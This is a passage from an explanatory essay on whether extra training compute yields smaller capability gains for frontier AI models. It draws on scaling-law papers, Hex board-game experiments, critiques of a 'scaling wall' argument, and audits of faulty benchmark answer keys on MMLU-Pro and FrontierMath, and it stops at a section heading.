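# Does Compute Buy Less at the AI Frontier? Returns to Scale Across the Range of Model Capability

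## How returns to compute are measured, with the board game Hex as an example

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, until the outputs fit a large body of data. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Models trained with more compute have generally performed better, and developers have multiplied training compute year after year. It is harder to tell whether each multiplication still improves the best models as much as weaker ones, partly because people measure improvement in several incompatible ways.

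Some developers publish their compute figures. Where they don't, outsiders work from the chips a company used and for how long, or from the size of the model and of its training data. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, an online data collection that draws on the records of the research nonprofit Epoch AI, counts the main training run together with the later fine-tuning. The usual shortcut for language models is

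$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain where the six comes from. Each parameter costs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works backward through the network to correct it. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, comes out at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The highest estimate so far, according to Our World in Data, belongs to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026, at about 9.4 × 10^26.

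Researchers mostly measure performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, is a typical benchmark. Epoch AI found that models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP mostly scored near the 25% expected from guessing, and that above this level scores rose by around 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the numbers are out of date, but the 12-point rise illustrates a slope, which is the gain in a stated measure when training compute increases tenfold.

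The frontier consists of the highest-scoring models at a given date, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. The efficiency frontier consists of the models that reach a given score with the least training compute so far. In the same GPQA results, the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, scored 33%. Eleven months later, DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% with about a twentieth of the compute. DeepSeek-V2 used very little compute for its score, but it was never at the frontier because Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had already scored 48%.

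Forecasters care about the slope at the top because compute is the one ingredient of AI progress that they can count in advance, from chip orders and budgets. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold each year, which is 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount to some measure of capability, compute alone adds 0.7 of that amount each year. If the slope at the top is half the average slope, a forecaster who uses the average will expect twice the gain that compute produces. Compute growth may also slow. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of it since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that by around 2027 runs will last about nine months, beyond which they stop making economic sense.

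### The power laws for prediction error

The expectation that returns would be smooth came from measurements of something simpler than benchmark scores. A language model in training predicts the next token of a text, and its loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A perfect prophet would have a loss of zero. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with compute split well between model size and data, the loss fell as a power law:

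$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here C_c is a constant from the fit. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, whatever the starting amount. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute with no visible bend at the upper end. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that it had to bend eventually, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reduce its loss to zero.

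Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave this unpredictability a term of its own. From more than 400 training runs they estimated

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The constant E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would suffer. The term with N is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the term with D the penalty for finite training. If a developer always picks the best N and D for the budget, the two penalties together shrink in proportion to C raised to −αβ/(α+β), which is about −0.15. Each tenfold of compute then removes some 30% of whatever loss remains above E.

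Whether returns to compute appear to diminish depends on how they are measured. With the published constants, going from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.13, while going from 10^25 to 10^26 lowers it by less than 0.05, about a third as much. But both increases remove the same share, 30%, of the loss that could still be removed.

The formula's general shape looks solid, but its predictions do not look reliable to the third decimal place when extrapolated over four orders of magnitude in compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local empirical models whose slopes differ between experimental settings. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curvature in the line of lowest loss per FLOP, so that fits to small models and fits to large ones gave different predictions. Some curvature is expected, since an irreducible term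 would by itself bend the raw loss on logarithmic axes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann formula, fitted to smaller runs, predicted larger ones poorly, and did worse as the gap in compute widened.

Loss also doesn't directly measure how useful a model is. Kaplan and colleagues listed as an open problem whether steady improvement in loss would carry over to the tasks people care about. A smooth loss curve is a reason to expect smooth benchmark scores only when combined with an explanation of how loss turns into correct answers. That explanation has to allow for benchmark scores, unlike losses, having both a minimum and a maximum.

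### What people mean by diminishing returns

People who say that scaling has hit a wall, or that returns are diminishing, could mean the gain per extra FLOP, the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, or the gain per tenfold increase when performance is measured on a scale with no ceiling. A model can do badly on one of these measures and well on another.

Take the gain per extra FLOP. Charts of AI progress nearly always have a logarithmic compute axis, on which each equal step to the right is a multiplication by ten. A straight line on such a chart has the form

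$$S = a + b\log_{10} C,$$

and its slope per FLOP is b/(C ln 10), which shrinks in proportion as C grows. With Epoch AI's 12 points per tenfold, the move from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP costs 9 × 10^24 FLOP and brings 12 points. The next 12 points cost 9 × 10^25. Each FLOP in the second step bought a tenth of what it bought in the first, and the line is still straight.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) argues that OpenAI's charts for its o1 model show steeply falling returns. Accuracy on competition mathematics rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so equal gains in accuracy need exponentially growing resources. Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 looks just as bad, because halving the loss means doubling compute twenty times, a factor of about a million. The arithmetic is right. The essay also explains that companies pay anyway because a model's commercial value might grow much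 faster than its score, and because they had a lot of room to increase spending before money ran out.

This kind of diminishing return holds at every point on the line, so we can't use it to conclude anything specific about the frontier. A developer with a weak model also has to multiply compute by ten to gain the next 12 points, and this was already true when scaling was widely considered impressive.

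The gain in points per tenfold is a better candidate, because it can really differ between weak and strong models. It does so for a dull reason, though. Scores cannot go below the test's floor or above its ceiling, so a curve of scores against the logarithm of compute has to flatten at both ends. The simplest curve that behaves like this is the logistic curve, or sigmoid:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b\log_{10} C)}}$$

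It is S-shaped, nearly flat close to 0% and 100%, and steepest at 50%. Turned around, the equation becomes a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\log_{10} C$$

The expression on the left is the log-odds, or logit, of the score. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. A one-point difference in score changes the log-odds more near 0% or 100% than near 50%, and the log-odds rise without limit as the score approaches 100%.

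Suppose accuracy on a benchmark follows such a curve, with a slope of 0.8 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. Each tenfold increase then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^0.8, or about 2.2. The gain in percentage points depends on the model's starting accuracy.

| Score before | Score after ten times the compute | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5% | 5.5 | 0.8 |
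| 50% | 69.0% | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 95.2% | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Measured in percentage points, returns more than triple between the weak model and the middling one, then fall sharply, even though the underlying slope is constant. The step from 90% to 95.2% looks small, but it removes more than half of the remaining errors, so it may be the more valuable step for a user who has to check every answer. Climbing from 5% to 95% on this curve takes more than seven tenfold increases in compute, so researchers who study only two or three of them will see only part of the curve and may mistake it for the whole.

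A test with a guessing floor needs one more correction. On a four-option test, a model that knows nothing scores 25%, and the log-odds of that score, about −1.1, would suggest some ability. Rescaling the score as (p − floor)/(ceiling − floor) before taking the log-odds corrects this, so a raw 40% counts as 20% of the usable range. Without this step, added compute seems to make no difference on GPQA Diamond below 10^24 FLOP and then to produce a sudden improvement, when the models may have been improving all along in ways the test was too hard to detect.

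The remaining measure is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute on a scale without a ceiling, which is the most relevant to the argument about the frontier. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a one-line note on the website gwern.net, proposes reserving the phrase "diminishing returns" for results that fall short of what the known power laws predict. By that definition, a falling gain per FLOP doesn't count, and neither does a score that stops rising because the test has no questions left to get right.

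Almost any rising curve can be turned into a straight line by choosing the right vertical scale, which is a problem for nearly every study of language models. If an analyst picks log-odds because the data look straight on that scale, the straightness is not a discovery. The scale needs to have a meaning independent of compute, as it can in games.

### Hex, where perfect play is known

Hex is a two-player board game in which players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped grid of hexagons, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite sides. The rules are simple, draws are impossible, and computers can play perfectly on small boards. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used Hex to study, in a controlled setting, how playing strength depends on compute.

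The players were neural networks trained with DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm, in which a network learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves to find better ones than it would pick without searching. Jones trained about 200 networks of various sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved snapshots during training, which produced about 2,800 agents, each with a known amount of training compute. Every pair of snapshots on the same board size then played 1,024 matches, for a total of about 700 million. Training took around 500 hours in total on single graphics cards. To fix the top of the scale, Jones had the strongest agents play MoHex, a program that plays these boards perfectly. They matched it, so the top of the scale represented perfect play rather than just the best play in the experiment.

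Jones expressed strength in Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. If player i has a rating R_i and player j a rating R_j, the expected share of wins for i is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

This is the logistic curve again. An Elo gap is the log-odds of winning, scaled so that 400 points correspond to a factor of ten in the odds. Elo gaps therefore predict who beats whom, and their meaning doesn't depend on compute. The scale has no maximum, so any limit has to come from the game.

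For each board size, Jones found the efficiency frontier defined above, which is the best rating that any agent reached at each level of compute. All seven frontiers had the same shape. They were flat at very low compute, where agents played no better than random, then rose in a straight line by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, and flattened again at perfect play.

An agent wins about 5% of its games against a fixed opponent who is 500 Elo stronger. With ten times the training compute it wins 50%, with a hundred times about 95%, and with a thousand times 99.7%. Each tenfold increase adds the same 500 Elo, but the win rate against this opponent rises by 45 points, 45 points and then 5. Anyone who looked only at that win rate might well conclude that more compute had almost stopped helping.

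Jones's best-known figure is that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two thirds of the games. Jones noted that a toy contest behaves the same way. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins exactly two thirds of the time. Each agent may therefore have, in effect, a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, though Jones treated the match as a coincidence until someone tested it elsewhere. The match is also only approximate. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out that two thirds corresponds to 400 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. At Jones's measured slope, the win rate is nearer 70%.

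Board size changed where the incline began and ended, but not its steepness. Each step up in board size raised the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold. Jones writes that the compute needed for any progress beyond random play rose fourfold per step, but the paper's fitted coefficients imply that it only about doubled, and Jones does not explain the discrepancy. The table below uses the coefficients, which give a rating on the incline of −430·b + 510·log₁₀C − 4400 for board width b and compute C, with perfect play at zero.

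| Board | Elo gap between random and perfect play | Compute at first progress (FLOP) | Compute at perfect play (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 240 | 5 × 10^10 | 1 × 10^11 |
| 5×5 | 780 | 2 × 10^11 | 7 × 10^12 |
| 7×7 | 1,320 | 9 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^14 |
| 9×9 | 1,860 | 4 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^16 |

On the smallest board, the agents go from hopeless to perfect play within half an order of magnitude of compute, while on the largest this takes more than three and a half. At 10^13 FLOP, a tenfold increase in compute adds no Elo on a 5×5 board but the full 500 Elo on a 9×9 board, with the same agents and training method. Elo therefore rose at a constant rate per tenfold increase in compute until the agents could no longer improve at the task, and a larger board restored that rate.

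Some of that constancy comes from Jones's choice of model. The model fits the same slope to all boards, with sharp corners at both ends, so it could not have captured a gentle bend. Still, the data lie close to the lines, and fits to the small boards predicted the frontiers of the larger ones well, with errors that shrank quickly as Jones added boards. Elo ratings also assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin, which isn't always true of real players. To check whether this mattered, Jones rated every agent against one top agent only. The results were noisier, but the pattern was much the same.

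Jones also varied the compute that agents use while playing, which corresponds to inference compute in language models. In the main experiment, every agent searched a tree of 64 positions per move. When Jones varied the size of the search on the 9×9 board, agents could trade one kind of compute for the other, with ten times more training compute reducing the search needed for the same strength by a factor of about fifteen. The gain of 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute therefore measures the return to training compute with search held fixed, which is easy to do in a board game.

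Returns to compute seem to be constant in other games too, but their size varies. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents and rated 1,326 of them on Connect Four and 714 on Pentago, a game of five in a row with rotating board sections. In both games, the best rating rose linearly with the logarithm of compute until play was optimal, which they checked with solvers. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 220 Elo, much less than in Hex, so an agent with twice the compute of its opponent would win only about 59% of games. Neumann and Gros had no firm explanation for the difference.

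Performance can also plateau while there is still room to improve. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained agents on Checkers and on Oware, a West African game of sowing and capturing seeds. Strength rose with network size up to a point, after which larger networks played worse. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents trained with different settings got higher ratings. In both games, many different openings lead to a comparatively small set of endings, so late positions are among the most frequent in the training data. The largest networks improved on those positions at the expense of the early ones that decide the game. This finding concerns network size, not the best result per unit of compute, so it doesn't contradict Jones. But it means that a plateau can come from a flaw in the training method, and without a perfect player for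 comparison, nobody could tell whether the cause was such a flaw or perfect play.

### Why language models allow no such clean test

Language models have no equivalent of MoHex, because nobody knows what perfect performance at writing software or answering scientific questions would be. A model with the top score on a benchmark might still improve on harder questions. Language models also don't usually play each other. Researchers have tried to address these problems by inferring a single ability score from results on many benchmarks of different difficulty. This removes the ceiling on scores, but makes the scale depend on the choice of tests and on a statistical model.

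Training methods also change from one language model to the next. Jones could train 200 networks in one way and vary only size, board and duration. Hoffmann and colleagues note that developers can typically train the largest language models only once. The next model will use different data and methods. DeepSeek-V2 beat GPT-4 with a twentieth of the compute, which reflects eleven months of improved methods and anything else the two companies did differently. Developers also depart from the most efficient split of compute between model size and training duration. Kaplan and colleagues observed in 2020 that researchers typically trained smaller models for longer than was most efficient because of hardware constraints. Such a model scores lower than its training compute would allow, so a chart that includes it will show a flatter or more uneven slope for reasons unrelated to returns.

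Changes in how people use a model can also outweigh the gains the slope predicts. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes an extrapolation in which a billion-dollar version of a model would pass about 80% of its tests and a trillion-dollar version 90%. The record had already passed both figures, because users had found more inventive ways to apply existing models.

The compute figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of more than five. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that leaves nearly 9 points of uncertainty about where the model belongs on the line. Other models have no estimate at all. In the same GPQA results, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored 58%, ahead of every model with a known or estimated compute figure, but neither had one. The situation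 has hardly improved since. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database lack a figure, and that many of these are the newest leading ones. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a recent disclosure by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, many of them considerably less. Because this is only an upper limit for an unnamed group of models, it can't be used to estimate a slope.

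## MMLU-Pro and the claim that scaling has hit a wall

Scores flatten near the top of any test, but Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, interprets one such slowdown as a limit on language models themselves. Shukla gives exact numbers, so we can check how much of the slowdown comes from the models and how much from the test.

MMLU-Pro is a set of over 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 academic subjects. It keeps a filtered set of questions from an older test called MMLU, adds harder ones and raises the number of options from four to ten. Shukla draws a logistic curve of MMLU-Pro accuracy against training compute. The curve reaches 90%, which Shukla treats as a rough proxy for artificial general intelligence, at about 10^25 FLOP, and it levels off near 95%. Past that point, the gain per tenfold increase in compute is proportional to C^−0.554, where C is training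 compute, so it shrinks by a factor of 3.6 with each tenfold increase. Shukla concludes that each further tenfold increase adds only 1 to 2 percentage points, and that "the mathematics proves" a wall exists.

### A curve through two models

Shukla anchored the curve to only two models, Meta's Llama 3-70B at about 10^24 FLOP and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at about 10^25, and gave no source for either figure. Epoch AI estimates 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP for Llama 3-70B. If that estimate is right and the Claude figure stands, the two models differ in compute by a factor of only 1.3, and a curve through both would be implausibly steep.

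Shukla also takes 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues as the compute exponent, but in their formula it applies to the number of parameters. The compute exponent is about 0.15, well outside the 0.26 to 0.42 range that Shukla allows for uncertainty. With an exponent of 0.34, each tenfold increase in compute would remove 54% of the removable loss instead of 30%, so a curve based on 0.34 flattens too early. Shukla doesn't show how loss is converted to accuracy, so it's hard to tell how much this error matters.

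Better data wouldn't rescue the inference, though. Take a logistic curve with ceiling A and a constant slope of b log-odds per tenfold. Near the top, the distance still to go is approximately

$$A - p \approx k\,C^{-b/\ln 10},$$

where k is a constant, and the gain per tenfold is about b times that distance. So the gain falls as a power of compute even though b never changes. An exponent of 0.554 corresponds to b = 0.554 × ln 10, or 1.28, which means that each tenfold multiplies the odds of a right answer by 3.6. Shukla's shrinkage factor is the same 3.6. A model that improved at a perfectly steady rate in log-odds, forever, would produce the wall.

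Shukla also lists the slope at three levels of compute. The table compares those figures with an ordinary logistic curve that has a constant slope of 1.28, passes through 90% at 10^25 FLOP and has its ceiling at 100%.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Accuracy on the ordinary curve | Errors per 1,000 questions | Slope on that curve (points per tenfold) | Slope given by Shukla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 90.0% | 100 | 11.5 | about 12 |
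| 10^26 | 97.0% | 30 | 3.7 | about 3 |
| 10^27 | 99.1% | 9 | 1.1 | under 1 |

The match is close, which is a problem for an asymptote of 95%. On the ordinary curve, the first tenfold increase in compute beyond 10^25 FLOP adds seven points, and only the second adds about two. Each increase removes 70% of the remaining errors.

Scores since then haven't settled the matter. In Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026), a leaderboard last updated on 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 92.4%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 91.6% and Claude Fable 5 at 91.5%. Claude Opus 4.1, the upper anchor of Shukla's curve, has 87.9% in its better setting. Fable 5.1 has closed 37% of the gap that Opus 4.1 left if the highest achievable score is 100%, and 63% if it is 95%. How much progress the 4.5-point gain represents therefore depends on the ceiling, which nobody has measured.

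Vals AI has stopped running MMLU-Pro on new models because scores have saturated, and the top 59 entries now lie within about seven points of one another. With 12,000 questions, sampling noise is only about a quarter of a point. The harder problem is telling whether a model that gains another point has learned something or has become better at matching a faulty answer key.

### Four ways a test bends the curve

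A percentage correct averages over thousands of questions that may behave very differently. Psychologists who design exams have long modelled the questions one at a time, using a method called item response theory. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, apply it to language models with this formula for the probability that model m matches the key on question i:

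$$P = c_i + \frac{d_i - c_i}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability and b the question's difficulty. The parameter a measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The floor c is roughly the chance of guessing right, and the ceiling d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the answer key.

Guessing inflates the scores of weak models most. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest among n options, it scores k + (1 − k)/n. On a four-option test, knowing the answers to another 10% of the questions raises the score by 7.5 points. With MMLU-Pro's ten options, it raises the score by nine points, and a model that knows 90% of the answers scores 91%. Guessing therefore has little to do with the flattening that worries Shukla.

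Wrong answers in the key matter much more for models with high scores. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of the questions in the original MMLU contain errors. In virology, the worst subject, 57% of the checked questions had some fault, and 33% had a wrong answer in the key. We can't apply these rates to MMLU-Pro, whose makers filtered the old questions and had experts verify them. But some errors remained. Land and Bikel found mistakes from MMLU-Pro's key in later benchmarks that reused its questions. If 5% of the keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 95%, which is also where Shukla's curve levels off.

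Switching to log-odds does not remove this distortion. Suppose 5% of the answer keys are wrong and a model's true accuracy rises from 90% to 96%. Its score rises from 85.5% to 91.2%. In log-odds, the true gain is 0.98 and the measured gain is 0.56, so more than two fifths of the improvement is not measured. The MIT regression in the next section measures MMLU-Pro in log-odds, so this caveat applies to its strongest models.

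Uneven difficulty can produce a plateau even when the answer key has no errors. In a hypothetical test with 90 easy questions and 10 very hard ones, the log-odds of success on each question rise by 2 with each tenfold increase in compute. Models have a 50% chance of success at 10^23 FLOP on the easy questions and at 10^28 on the hard ones. The total score is 88.4% at 10^25 FLOP, 90.0% at 10^26, 91.2% at 10^27, 95.0% at 10^28 and 98.8% at 10^29. An analyst with data only up to 10^27 FLOP would probably fit a ceiling just above 90%, which the next model would exceed.

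Contamination, meaning that test questions have leaked into the training data, can make the slope of the curve look too shallow or too steep. If every model has memorised the same tenth of a test, a rise in real accuracy from 50% to 90% appears as a rise from 55% to 91%, so the slope looks too shallow. If newer and larger models have memorised more than older ones, it looks too steep. Analysts can detect some contamination using questions with wrong answer keys, since a model that reasons well should disagree with those keys. Land and Bikel found that one model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with apparently mislabelled answers 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. Memorised answers or tuning aimed at the benchmark could explain the gap, but analysts can't tell which from the response data.

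### What evidence for a wall would look like

A better case for a wall than the last ten points of MMLU-Pro could start from Hoffmann's law for prediction error, in which each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by a smaller absolute amount than the one before. If useful abilities depend on that absolute amount, scores on every test, including hard ones, should begin to flatten at some level of compute. Buyers would also notice that a model ten times as expensive to train did their work barely any better. This argument is coherent, and the fact that test scores have a maximum doesn't refute it.

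To support the claim that scaling has hit a wall, someone would have to show that scores level off below the ceiling of a carefully audited test, and that scores on harder tests level off at about the same amount of compute. The models should also come from one family and share the same training methods. Otherwise, a change of method that happens to lower scores can be mistaken for a failure of scale.

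The remaining mistakes would also be informative. Land and Bikel fit each question's curve twice, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0. When the second version fits better, stronger models are less likely to choose the keyed answer, which suggests that the key is wrong. They applied this method to 114 models and seven benchmarks, which did not include MMLU-Pro. GPT-5.4 classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions as mislabelled, based on verdicts from several strong models. This check can't distinguish a wrong key from a misconception shared by all the strong models. Still, Shukla's reading would gain a good deal of support if the best models' errors on MMLU-Pro were scattered over the wrong options instead of converging on one.

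Shukla's claim is also narrower than the essay's title suggests, because it concerns only scale. Shukla expects further progress from better training after the main run and from models that spend longer on each answer. Later gains from such methods therefore don't contradict the claim, but they do count against treating a plateau on one test as a limit on what language models can achieve.

### The flat stretch at the bottom

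GPQA Diamond had the opposite distortion, because models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP mostly scored near chance. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 2-70B scored 25% with 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and DeepSeek LLM 67B scored 21% with about the same amount. Mistral 7B scored 14%. Some weak models scored below chance because they didn't format their answers correctly, so the low end of the curve partly measured how well models followed instructions.

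The slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP is fairly rough. Llama 3-70B scored 38% and Llama 3.1-70B scored 45%, although their estimated compute is the same. Llama 3.1-405B used 4.8 times as much compute as Llama 3.1-70B and scored six points higher, or nine points per tenfold increase. But each score has a standard error of two or three points, so this pair is consistent with anything from no gain to about 20 points per tenfold increase. Accuracy on MATH Level 5, a set of competition mathematics problems, also rose with compute.

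The GPQA line was much too low as a forecast. Extended from 25% at 10^24 FLOP to 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, Our World in Data's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, it predicts a score of 61%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 96.0%. Developers had changed their methods a great deal in the meantime, so the 35-point gap doesn't measure the return to training compute, but it does show how far a line fitted to one generation of models can miss the frontier two years later.

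A flat start followed by a steep rise can also come from the scoring rule. Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), in response to reports that some abilities appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) illustrates it with multiplication. A model writes the product digit by digit, and one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, so a model that gets 80% of the digits right earns no more credit than one that gets 30%. If each of k steps succeeds independently with probability p, the answer is right with probability p^k.

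| Success rate per step | One-step task | Ten-step task | Hundred-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The error rate per step in each row is a tenth of that in the row above. Going from the second row to the third adds less than one point on the one-step task and more than 50 on the hundred-step task. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore make a smooth improvement look like a sudden jump on long tasks, while the same improvement may barely show on short questions. The numbers are only a guide because they assume that steps are independent. Real steps rarely are, since models sometimes notice and fix their mistakes.

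Later results suggest that all-or-nothing scores do hide partial ability, at least on some problems. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI whose answers are nearly impossible to guess. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers. A single run solved 29% of the problems, while 46% were solved at least once in the 32 runs. Each doubling of attempts added less, from over five percentage points at the start to 1.5 at the end. A further 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems all failed. This doesn't quite prove that partial ability was absent, because a model with even odds of getting each step right would need about 709 attempts at a ten-step problem for an even chance of solving it once.

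### Two readings that events overtook

Lohn's analysis is also the source of the CSET estimate for billion-dollar and trillion-dollar models. It starts from a chart in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report. The chart covers 23 programming problems from the third-easiest of six difficulty levels. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate, which is sensible because the logarithm of p^k is k times the logarithm of p, so the sudden jump disappears. Lohn converted the results back into pass rates and assumed that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train. The curve gave 64% for a $10 million model and 74% at GPT-4's budget, and Lohn extended it to get the 80% and roughly 90% mentioned earlier.

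When Lohn published this in December 2023, a system built on GPT-4, with adaptations for programming, already held the record on the full set of problems at 94.4%. Lohn calculated that reaching that score by scaling alone would have cost more than a quadrillion dollars. The record and the curve are not quite comparable, because the record covered all the problems and the curve only 23 of them. GPT-4 had a reported 67% on the full set, below the curve's 74%, so the adaptations added even more than the curve suggests. Lohn's estimate may have been quite reasonable for bigger models used in the same way, but, as Lohn pointed out, it was useless for predicting the best score anyone would get.

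Scores rose more dramatically on FrontierMath. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains problems that can take a specialist days. The best Tier 4 score was about 5% at launch in July 2025 and 97.6% fourteen months later.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
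| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% | original |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 88% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | corrected |

The early figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers GPT-5 Pro, and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, which reports that GPT-5.2 Pro beat the previous best of 19%. The next two come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. By then the record had risen from 31% to 38% and then by less than two points, which could have looked like a wall at about 40%.

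Much of that apparent wall came from errors in the test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in June that an audit had found small but critical errors in 42% of the problems. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, staff corrected twelve of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If correct solutions to those 19 problems earned no credit, a flawless mathematician would have scored about 62% on the old version.

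Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post that relies partly on a secondary leaderboard, reports that GPT-5.5 went from about 35% on the old Tier 4 to 72.5% on the corrected one. The two runs may have differed in other settings, so the 37-point gain is only a rough guide to the effect of the corrections. Still, the whole rise from 5% to 97.6% shouldn't be credited to better models, let alone to compute. The corrections can't explain all of it either, because on the corrected test OpenAI lists 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% (40 of the 41 private problems) for GPT-6 Astra.

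The audit also changes how to interpret the repeated GPT-5 runs. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled those runs with others from many models and found that 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once. It estimated that this share would stay below 70% however many times the runs were repeated, and it allowed for 10% of the problems being faulty. After the audit, 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers were corrected or removed, so 57% had been sound from the start, the same share that had been solved. The match may be partly luck, since a flawed problem can still have a usable answer. Still, it looks as if the models of late 2025 had together solved nearly everything that was solvable, and the ten problems that remained unsolved after 100 extra attempts may have had wrong answers on file. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 in a single run.

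Leaked answers could explain a rise this fast. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of the withheld ones. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the figures were 18% and 50%. Leakage would tend to raise scores on the problems OpenAI has, the opposite of this pattern. These results are some evidence against leakage, but they aren't conclusive, because the samples are small and the difference for GPT-5.4 Pro was not statistically significant.

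With Tier 4 saturated, researchers have moved to problems no human has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* collects 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs mechanically, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Since it is at the ceiling of Tier 4 and close to the floor of this test, neither score is much use for measuring a slope. The Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to avoid this problem by combining many tests into one scale.

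## The MIT regression on 809 language models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fits a regression to 809 models on MMLU-Pro, the same test on which Shukla drew a curve through two models. To explain why some models score higher than others, the three MIT researchers considered compute, methods that the whole field shares, and a "secret sauce" known only to particular companies. Their main finding is that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. A table in their appendix bears more directly on returns to scale. It shows that, among the major developers, a tenfold increase in compute is associated with less than half as much improvement for large models as for small ones.

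### The data and the regression

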